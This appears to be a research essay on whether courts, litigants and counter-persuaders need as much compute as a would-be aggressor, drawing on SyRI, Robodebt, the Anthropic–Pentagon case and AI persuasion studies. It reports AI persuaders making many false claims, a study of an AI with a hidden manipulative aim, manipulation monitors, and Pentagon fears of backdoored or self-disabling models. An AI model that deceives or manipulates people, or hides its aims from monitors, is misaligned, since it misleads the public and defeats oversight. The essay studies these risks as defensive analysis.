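SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government program that analysed personal data to predict who was likely to commit benefits or tax fraud. Jacobson (2020), in *Govt. use of AI to identify potential welfare fraud violates human rights*, reports that the government introduced it in 2014, and that privacy groups, the country's largest trade union federation and several citizens sued. The docket number dates the case to 2018. Philip Alston, then the UN's rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the judges a brief that warned of the threat to poor people's rights, according to the American Society of International Law.

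The claimants won on 5 February 2020. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) held that the law behind the system violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private and family life. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the judges couldn't verify its account of how SyRI worked. Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020) stresses the court's point that people need transparency to guard against abuse.

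So the claimants never had to show that SyRI picked the wrong people, which they could hardly have done without access to the model. The state had to justify the system and couldn't do so without revealing how it worked, so the secrecy helped the claimants, even though it would have prevented an outside audit.

The court ordered the government to stop using SyRI about two years after the suit began and six years after the system was introduced. The order covered only SyRI, and Rotterdam kept using its own fraud model until 2021.

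### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was much cruder than SyRI. To find people who had been overpaid benefits, the government took a person's annual income from the tax office and divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no earnings, averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The scheme would then calculate a debt that the person didn't owe.

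Deanna Amato challenged one of these debts with lawyers from a public legal service. The Canberra Times reported that the government conceded in a letter to the court in November 2019, the week before the hearing. Two days later Justice Davies made orders both sides had agreed to, saying that information could not have satisfied anyone that Amato owed the amount claimed. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) explains that the government had also added a penalty and taken Amato's tax refund. The government agreed to pay her A$92 in interest and her legal costs.

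By then the scheme had run for about four years. Money magazine's *Court approves $1.7 billion settlement for robodebt victims* says the government had raised A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts and recovered A$751 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each. A person could find the error with a payslip and a calculator, so lack of compute can't explain the delay.

A class action extended Amato's result to everyone else. Under the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), the government agreed to declarations that debts based solely on averaging were invalid, and to stop pursuing any of the 433,000 people affected. It also paid A$112 million in compensation, without admitting liability.

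Then a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, revealed what officials had known. This new evidence led to the original settlement being set aside, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The claimants could now allege misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

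The two settlements total nearly six times the first. The averaging was as wrong in 2021 as in 2026, but by 2026 the claimants had far better evidence of what officials knew. They got it from a new government's inquiry, and an aggressor who stays in power is unlikely to set one up.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most relevant American case concerns government pressure on Anthropic, an AI company. Anthropic let US defence agencies use Claude but refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

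No court has called this a power grab, but if a government can ruin a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance, it has removed one of the helpers that might refuse such requests.

Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later. The US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process before acting.

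In the argument about speech, the burden of proof shifted from Anthropic to the government. Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it *would* have taken the same actions regardless of the speech, not just that it could have.

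The government had little evidence that Anthropic was a threat. Its entire official rationale was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements, and Anthropic saw the papers behind the formal designation only after it sued. The memo warned of hidden backdoors and said that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The company submitted evidence that it can't access or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and nobody rebutted this. Two days after writing that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, the memo's author emailed the company about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

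By August the government's main technical worry was that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update. Anthropic could hardly prove that no future version of Claude would ever contain a hidden flaw, and searching for one could have used enormous amounts of compute. The speech claim didn't require Anthropic to prove this. Anthropic still had the burden of proof on its administrative procedure claims, but there Judge Lin mainly had to ask whether the government's own papers supported its decision.

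The remedy was limited. Lin struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on one claim because the record didn't show that their steps against Anthropic were final.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that this court refused to suspend the designation in April. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war.

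On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. That danger doesn't depend on Anthropic having remote access.

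Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two courts considered largely the same events but disagreed about motive and how far to trust the defence secretary. Testing Claude with more compute would probably not have changed either ruling. The case also does not show that ordinary people can bring similar challenges, since Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits at once.

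### Slow courts, secret evidence and disobedience

Courts can act in days, as the preliminary injunction shows, but a final decision usually takes much longer. *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* challenges the Trump administration's policy of deporting foreign students and scholars for their political views. The professors won at trial in September 2025, but the appeal was still under way more than a year later, with a government brief dated 29 October 2026 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Government's Response and Reply*, 2026). In a separate case in August 2026, Judge Noël Wise also held that deporting foreign students for their speech is unconstitutional (Spitalniak, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*, 2026).

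Both suits target a policy, so even if officials used AI to search for students to deport, the claimants wouldn't have to reproduce the search to show that its purpose was unlawful. The challenge therefore requires little compute, but the appeal is no faster, and an aggressor may need only a few weeks.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The state's refusal to disclose information about SyRI helped the claimants, but the same refusal might have succeeded if the state had invoked national security. In the United States, the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence even when that ends the case. The Washington panel's deference had a similar effect without any secrecy, because the panel accepted a thin justification as sufficient. A plausible security claim can move the burden back onto the challenger, who may then have to prove things about a system that only the government can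 examine.

Officials can also avoid creating the evidence. Law360's *1st Circ. Hints Trump Admin Sought To Skirt Review Of Cuts* reports that federal appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the administration had tried to evade review by issuing no written guidance before it began closing programs. This is harder to do with AI agents, because they need instructions, unless the system deletes those instructions.

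A government may also disobey a court order. Lin noted in August that the government had complied with the preliminary injunction for more than five months, but *Lawfare*, the legal site that published Morse's article, runs a project tracking government non-compliance in habeas corpus cases, which challenge a person's detention. Compliance depends on officials who will carry out an order, and an aggressor may have replaced them with AI.

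### When filings multiply

AI can also make the courts a bottleneck. The Anthropic appeal gives some idea of how much judges already have to read. Between 12 and 17 March 2026, twelve groups of outsiders, including 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians, filed briefs supporting the company's request to suspend the designation. These briefs came to about 46,500 words, compared with 13,000 in the two parties' own papers on that request, according to word counts listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

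There is no sign that AI wrote any of these briefs. At 250 words a minute, a judge could read them in a little over three hours. A hundred times as many would take about eight working weeks. At $10 per million tokens, a leading model could read that larger set for around $62, but a judge who relies on its summary has delegated part of the decision to the model.

Even a modest increase in filings can overwhelm a court that is close to its limit. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 motions a month and receives 900. If AI raises the number received to 1,100, the backlog grows by 100 a month, and after two years a new motion waits about ten weeks.

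The best-known count of AI's effect on court filings comes from Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, who had collected more than 500 court decisions about AI-invented citations and similar errors by November 2025. Many involved people without a lawyer. The count doesn't measure how many filings used AI well, or how many people would have given up without it. But it suggests that AI helps poorer litigants write filings more than it helps them get those filings right, since they often have nobody to check the result.

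Richer parties can pay someone to check AI-drafted filings. Suppose a company has a model write 100 motions of 5,000 words each, at $50 per million tokens. The writing costs about $33. If the other side's lawyer spends ten hours on each reply, at $300 an hour, the replies cost $300,000. Drafting them with AI might cut the time to two hours each, but they would still cost $60,000, and the poorer side could still run out of money first. It would need more lawyers' hours, which matching the company's compute wouldn't supply.

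AI helps the poorer side when the richer side buries it in documents. At the prices assumed earlier, using AI to read even a collection as large as the Panama Papers would cost around $8,300, which a legal charity might be able to raise.

Courts can limit the flood of filings because they control what they accept. In the Anthropic appeal, the parties' main papers ran to 5,188 and 5,162 words, just under the federal limit of 5,200 for such filings, and the court refused a one-page brief from a member of the public. American lawyers must also sign what they file, and judges can punish them for filing papers merely to cause delay. But strict limits can shut out honest claimants, especially those who don't know the rules.

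Reading and replying to motions are race tasks, because the work grows with the number the other side files. Showing that a method is unlawful is a threshold task. Robodebt involved both kinds of task. Giving each of the 433,000 people two hours of a lawyer's time to fight their own debt would have taken about 430 working years, whereas the class action challenged the averaging method once for all of them. An aggressor could try to prevent this by using AI to give each person a slightly different reason, so that no single ruling covers everyone.

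## Persuading a population and answering the persuader

Undoing propaganda requires reaching and convincing each person who believed it, whereas a class action can protect hundreds of thousands of people who never hear the case argued. An aggressor with more chips can hold more conversations and use a better model in each. Answering a persuader is therefore the kind of check most likely to require matching the aggressor's compute.

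How far a campaign moves a population depends on its reach and on how far it moves each person it gets to. If it reaches R people out of N and moves each by e points on a 100-point scale of agreement, the average opinion shifts by

(R/N) × e

The premise that defenders can check a power grab without reaching everyone the aggressor reaches holds when a judge or a few dozen legislators decide the matter. It fails in a referendum, such as one on abolishing term limits, because each voter the aggressor persuades adds to the aggressor's total unless someone persuades them back.

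### What a larger model adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of people who had no such conversation.

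Across 17 base models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasion, and a hundredfold increase with 3.19 points. Post-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

This favors a checker with a smaller model. If the aggressor's model moves people by 10 points, the fitted line predicts that a model trained with a hundredth of the compute would move them by about 6.8. To match the aggressor, the checker would still need equal compute or better refinement. The line is less certain for the largest models, because size had no reliable effect among the commercial models.

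Refinement can make up for much of a model's small size. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had the persuader draft at least 12 replies each time and send the most promising. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, level with or ahead of the older GPT-4o. But the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations with real people. A company with millions of users can collect such conversations every day. A checker who paid $2.39 for each, roughly what an online survey platform charges, would spend about $135,000 for that many.

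A state's files on its citizens would give an aggressor little help in persuading them, because tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average. Instructing the model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence raised the effect much more, from 8.34 points to 10.60.

Many of those facts were wrong. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. Under those conditions the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so a checker may not lose much persuasiveness by sticking to the truth. Refuting every false claim would be harder.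 Twenty million such conversations would contain about 130 million false claims, and although many would be repeats, each takes more effort to refute than to make, according to Brandolini's law. The conversations are also private, so fact-checkers wouldn't see most of the claims.

Newer models are more persuasive than the earlier ones whose results reassured researchers. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first of their two experiments, a conversation with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. People spent longer with the AI than with the video, which probably explains some of the difference. Instructing models to use facts and evidence made some more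 persuasive but OpenAI's less so, so the best instruction seems to depend on the model.

### Against champion debaters

A checker might prefer to use human persuaders instead of AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in 18,978 conversations. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and earned more if they came closer to the AI's results. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. None of the 275 people tested in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

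The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. This narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1, under an estimate that lets the AI's effect differ between studies. The researchers also limited the AI to the debaters' pace, so that it replied with about 50 words after a minute and a half instead of 294 words in under a second. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely tracked how far people's views moved.

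So a checker without AI would lose these contests, though the debaters achieved nearly two thirds of the AI's effect. The larger problem is that people can't hold enough conversations. The median conversation took 14 minutes, so one debater would need 467,000 hours, or about 230 working years, to hold two million of them. An AI can hold them at the same time. The checker therefore needs some AI, though probably not one as good as the aggressor's best model.

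Human persuaders may do better outside an experiment. Everyone in these studies argued with strangers, and people often trust a message from a friend or a doctor more. A messaging service could also impose the AI's handicap by limiting how much and how fast an account can write. This would take almost no compute, but the service would have to cooperate, and an aggressor could try to get around the limits by using more accounts.

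### What an audience costs

Survey participants are paid to talk to a chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of getting people to do so in real life. They spent $199.74 on advertising on Meta's platforms, which produced 55 conversations at $3.63 each. Running the model added about five cents per conversation. They assumed that, as in their experiments, 5% of people who talked to the chatbot would still hold the new opinion about a month later, so each lasting convert would cost $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74.

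Offering people a dollar to talk lowered the cost to $53, and recruiting them through the survey platform Prolific lowered it to $48, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertising.

That comparison depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that a campaign video has only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, where people can ignore adverts. This was the most pessimistic estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median expert put the real effect at 14% of the experimental one, which would bring advertising to about $7 per convert, far cheaper than the chatbot. The researchers did not reduce the chatbot's effect in the same way. But models have since improved. If the chatbot's lasting effect has grown by half, in line with the AI's advantage over the video in the later experiment, its cost per convert falls to between $32 and $49.

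Compute hardly affects the cost of persuasion under any of these assumptions. The five cents spent on it is between 1% and 2% of the cost of a conversation, and free chips would have cut the cost of persuading one person from $74 to $73.

Money alone could not buy a large audience either. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering payment, 73 (under 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 converts.

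### Warning people first

A warning can protect people from AI persuasion without answering the AI's arguments, so the checker doesn't need to know what the aggressor is telling them. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In their study, 3,208 Americans talked with an AI that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a few sentences warning that such systems can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in their views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) and didn't significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

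The pooled result is stronger evidence than the results of the individual experiments. In the second of the two experiments, the general warning on its own narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference, which helps a checker who can't find out which side that is.

Telling people only that they are talking to an AI does not make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot and varied the notice shown with it. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points with no notice and 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3. Nearly everyone realised they were talking to an AI, even without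 the label. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to disclose this since August 2026, but in conversations like these the disclosure seems to tell people what they already know. Software that detects AI-written text would add little here for the same reason.

The fuller notice, unlike the general warning, depends on whoever runs the chatbot telling the truth about its instructions. An aggressor wouldn't, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

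*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested warning people during the conversation. In the study, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. An interface that pointed out each manipulative reply, and the motive behind it, cut the shift in beliefs by 78%. But the interface got this information from the AI's own plan, which an aggressor would keep secret. When a separate model tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human judges. The two judges agreed only moderately with each other, so a better model might not solve the problem.

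An independent monitor had some success in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). It ran on an open-weight model and checked for five kinds of manipulation, including flattery and the promotion of particular brands. Live warnings cut the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. The experiment had only 150 participants in five groups, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Most participants never flagged a manipulative reply themselves, with or without the warnings. Those who saw warnings may have become more cautious without working out what was wrong.

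*AI Watchdog* also tested briefing people in advance, known as inoculation or prebunking, and found no significant benefit. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines, reasoning that people who meet a weakened form of an argument learn to resist the full version. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation helped people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In five studies they also cite, it taught people to recognise emotional manipulation but helped them judge what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from posts and headlines, which can't respond to a reader's objections.

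Inoculation is attractive because it can reach many people. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes an experiment that ran 90-second videos about manipulation as YouTube adverts, which about 5.4 million people saw. Showing a warning once to 100 million people would cost between $270,000 and $5 million at the advertising prices Chen and colleagues collected, which run from $2.70 to $50 per thousand showings. However, the warnings that worked best appeared just before or during the conversation, so we shouldn't expect the same effect from an advert someone half watched weeks earlier.

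### Notes and replies

Checkers can reply publicly when the aggressor posts in public. On X, volunteers write Community Notes, short corrections that appear beneath a post once enough contributors with differing views have rated them helpful. According to research cited in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a note can cut the further spread of a misleading post by 61%.

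Most proposed notes never appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, reports that for 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note was ever rated helpful. If all these posts spread equally, a 61% reduction in sharing of the other 9% would reduce total sharing by about 5%, and by less when sharing before the note appears is included.

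The notes are also slow. For misleading posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before someone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the raters reached a verdict. A later analysis, *Better with Experience* (2026), found that each stage took between six and just over seven hours.

AI can shorten the first stage. X now lets AI systems propose notes, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that they have made the process faster and increased the number of notes that readers see. People still decide which notes appear. Even if AI wrote every note instantly, ratings would still take six or seven hours unless the raters also sped up. X could let AI rate the notes too, but then readers would have to trust whoever ran the AI, which the system exists largely to avoid.

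The evidence for individual replies is weaker. Li and colleagues asked 550 people to answer posts sceptical of vaccines, some with AI help. Those who had help rated their own replies as more effective, by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, but were no more willing to post them. These self-ratings don't show that anyone else would have found the replies more convincing.

Automated replies can also do harm. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, found that readers thought an AI's reply was more persuasive when it was adapted to the conversation and the person in a few specific ways, but less persuasive with several other adaptations. They cite a field experiment in which replies tailored to the post increased hostility, whereas a generic warning reduced later hateful posts. A checker with plenty of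 compute could easily flood a platform with replies that backfire.

One-to-one conversations look more promising. In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI that argued against conspiracy theories reduced belief in them by about 12 points, even when researchers removed its instruction to persuade and had it just provide relevant facts. Asking it to be brief halved its output without detectably weakening the effect. An honest checker can therefore be open about what its AI is doing, which is harder for an aggressor.

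### Twenty million conversations

Suppose an aggressor holds conversations with 20 million people in a country of 100 million and moves each by 8 points on a scale of agreement. The average shift across the country is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 points. That could decide a close vote, although a point on that scale isn't the same as a percentage point of votes.

The checker can try to change people's minds back or warn them beforehand. We assume that a reply from an equally good model exactly cancels the aggressor's effect on anyone who hears both, and that the fitted line for model size holds.

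| Check | People protected or won back | Points recovered out of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply from an equally good model | 2 million | 0.16 |
| Reply from a model trained with ten times the compute | 2 million | 0.19 |
| Reply from a model trained with a hundredth of the compute | 4 million | 0.19 |
| Reply from an equally good model | 10 million | 0.80 |
| Warning that halves the effect | 4 million | 0.16 |
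| Warning that halves the effect | All 20 million | 0.80 |

Doubling the audience more than offsets using a model trained with a hundredth of the compute. A warning that reaches everyone has as much effect as ten million successful conversations.

This takes little compute. In the later experiment by Chen and colleagues, the typical conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 757 words, or about 1,000 tokens, and the participant wrote 68 words. The chatbot also rereads the conversation and its instructions before each reply, which adds roughly 7,000 tokens of reading if the instructions are 500 tokens long. For 20 million conversations, the chatbot would read about 140 billion tokens and write 20 billion.

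At the illustrative prices used for the Panama Papers, a cheap open model would do this for $72,000 and a leading closed model for $2.4 million. The five cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 would give $1 million. On Kimi K3, the large open model, the work takes about 3.3 × 10²² operations, so the eight chips a newspaper might rent could finish in about seven weeks if they ran at full efficiency. (Writing uses chips less efficiently than reading, so it would take longer in practice.)

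Recruiting the 20 million people would cost between $47 million and $73 million at the prices in the earlier study, but it may not be possible. With under 1% of people responding to the advert, the aggressor would have to show it to more than two billion people, and the country has only 100 million.

Answering every conversation is a race task, and with equally good models the defender needs about as much compute as the aggressor (C(A)/A is about 1), so the case for parity is right in this narrow sense. But matching the aggressor's compute here costs at most a few million dollars, which a political party or a large charity could raise. Getting 20 million people to sit through a second conversation would be harder.

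The assumption that a reply cancels the original message is untested. No published trial seems to have exposed the same people to two opposed AI persuaders and measured their final opinions. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) comes closest, with experiments in which 480 people in Japan encountered a persuading AI and a second AI that could argue against it. It examined what people do when the second AI gives in. This suggests that an aggressor could mislead people by staging a debate against a weak opponent that it controls, but the study doesn't measure how much opinion a sincere opponent would win back.

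It is unclear whether a reply would win back people the aggressor has already persuaded. They may resent a second attempt to change their minds, or stick with what they heard first. But in the 2025 experiments, the people who initially disagreed with the AI changed their views the most, so people who have just adopted the aggressor's view may still be open to the other side.

### When the aggressor owns the channel

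The worked example leaves out how the aggressor found 20 million people. The obvious way is to control an assistant they already use. OpenAI alone serves around a billion users, and nobody has to pay them to talk to its assistant. An aggressor who controlled such an assistant would pay only for compute, about 12 cents per conversation with a leading model at the prices above, while the checker would still pay between $2.39 and $3.68 to recruit each person. The checker would need 20 to 30 times the aggressor's budget to hold the same number of conversations, and nearly all of the extra money would go to recruitment.

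The owner of a platform or chatbot can also block defences that need less compute. X decides whether Community Notes appear on X, and a company that runs a chatbot decides what notice appears above it. A monitor in the user's browser can start without the company's permission, but Facebook shut out researchers whose volunteers used a similar method to record its political adverts. A monitor that runs entirely on the user's own device would be harder to stop. Checkers can also put warnings on television, in schools or in the leaflet that comes with a ballot paper, as long as the aggressor doesn't control those too.

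In their study of debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides could use the best models, the companies that make them could still control which positions the models will argue for. A checker who depends on the aggressor's model might get refusals or weak help. Open-weight models avoid this problem but are a few points less persuasive.

The aggressor's advantage may be smaller than it looks in an experiment, because persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the aggressor's campaign faded at the same rate, its 1.6-point effect would shrink to about 0.24 points. The earlier study found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. An aggressor who knows this will wait until the last few weeks before a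 vote, or keep talking to people. A late campaign leaves little time for replies, which favours warning people in advance. But the effect of warnings may also fade, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day.

Most of the experiments also concerned ordinary policies, such as housing or the minimum wage, where each side has respectable arguments. Persuading people to accept a cancelled election could be much harder. The aggressor might not need to do this, though, because it might only need to make people doubt reports of its actions.

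People can always decline to talk to a machine, and the response to Chen and colleagues' adverts suggests that most will. People's stated attitudes are less clear. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described a planned campaign contact to 3,600 people in the United States and Britain. Respondents found the contact less acceptable, and thought worse of the organisation behind it, when the campaigner was a chatbot rather than a human, but they said they were just as willing to take part. Refusing to talk to chatbots protects people from the aggressor's but also keeps them from hearing the checker's.

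Someone who would never click on a political chatbot may still ask an AI assistant to explain the news, and a slight slant in millions of such answers wouldn't look like a campaign. Exposing the slant is a better response than arguing with each user. An outside auditor who gets the same answers as everyone else can measure a consistent slant with several hundred questions and publish the result as a warning, provided that some channel the AI company doesn't own will carry it.

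## Falling prices, longer reasoning and the checker's budget

Asking a chatbot several hundred questions costs well under $100. Other checks need far more compute, and the case against parity depends on checkers being able to afford it. The price of any given level of AI performance keeps falling, which helps them. But models now get many of their best results by using more compute on each question, which raises the cost.

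### Buying more attempts

Test-time compute is extra inference used on one problem. A checker can let the model reason longer, run it many times, or have a second model, called a verifier, choose among the attempts.

Longer reasoning improves results but quickly gets expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that draws on OpenAI's chart for its o1 model. A hundred times more inference raised o1's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, from around 20% to around 80%, so each tenfold increase added about 30 points. A company pays for training once, but reasoning costs money every time the model runs.

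Repeated attempts follow a simple formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A weak model that finds the hidden flaw in a program once in a hundred tries has a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 300. But about 297 of its 300 reports will be wrong, and the checker has to identify the correct ones. This is easy for some problems, such as factoring a large number, where one multiplication shows whether an answer is right. If the checker can't tell the reports apart and picks one at random, its chance of picking a correct one is still 1%, so using 300 times the compute hasn't improved its odds.

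A fallible verifier recovers part of the gain. If it accepts 95% of correct reports and 5% of wrong ones, it accepts about 18 of the 300, and 16% of those are correct. Somebody still has to check those 18 by hand, but that is much less work than checking all 300.

Real attempts aren't independent either. If the model has a 2% chance per attempt of finding each flaw in one half of the total, and no chance of finding the rest, its average is still 1%, but no number of attempts will find more than half of the flaws.

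### Cheap verifiers and costly ones

*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of verifier under a fixed budget. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about each attempt before judging it. A discriminative verifier reads the attempt once and scores it.

In one experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters attempted problems from the 2025 AIME. A single attempt was right 51.9% of the time. Taking the most common answer among 32 attempts, which needs no verifier, raised accuracy to 66.6%. Choosing the attempt that a small discriminative verifier scored highest raised it only to 60.8%, but combining the verifier's scores with the votes raised it to 69.1%.

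Producing the 32 attempts took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem. Scoring them added 2% to that, while having a generative verifier judge each one once added more than 150%. At equal total budgets, scoring combined with voting performed better until the budget reached about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Beyond that, further attempts added so little that using the compute for generative verification worked better.

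A newsroom on a tight budget should therefore buy more attempts and a cheap verifier, provided that its question resembles a mathematics problem. Voting needs answers that match exactly, and 32 readings of an ambiguous memo won't match. The verifier learned from 11,420 sets of answers that software had marked against known solutions, and nobody has that many marked examples of coup planning. Some of the skill does carry over, because the verifier still beat voting by 2.1 points on science questions, which it hadn't trained on.

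Buying more attempts can even make results worse. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, cite research in which this happened when an unreliable verifier guided a wider search. With more candidates, the top score is more likely to belong to a wrong answer that the verifier overrates. Their own method uses the scores to favour promising steps without always choosing the highest-scoring one, and it got more answers right on average than the alternatives they tried.

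### How fast prices have fallen

GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, did better than GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI compared many such cases and found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the level.

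That series covers prices between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI, which publishes it, wrote in February 2026 that it leaves out reasoning models and is unusually prone to distortion by models that do well on a test because their training included it. The newer estimate is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, reaching 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost.

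Prices fell more slowly by other measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the cost of a correct answer on two mathematics tests. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020 and that the price of economy models halved every 1.10 years.

| What fell in price | Fall per year | A $1 million check after three years at this rate |
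|---|---|---|
| A correct answer on MATH 500 | 24.5 times | $70 |
| A fixed capability, Epoch AI's upper figure | 10 times | $1,000 |
| A fixed capability, Epoch AI's lower figure | 5 times | $8,000 |
| A correct answer on AIME 2024 | 3.23 times | $30,000 |
| A token from an economy model | 1.9 times | $150,000 |

The figures probably vary so widely because they measure different things. The last row tracks the price per token without adjusting for improvements in the models, so it understates how fast the price of a given capability has fallen. The benchmark figures may overstate that fall. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks but tend to be brittle elsewhere, and that models below some size may never have strong general abilities. A checker interpreting an unusual document should expect prices to fall more slowly than the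 benchmarks suggest.

Bills have still gone up. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimated that an AI agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. In August it forecast that the inference cost of each agentic workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that use is growing faster than unit costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising.

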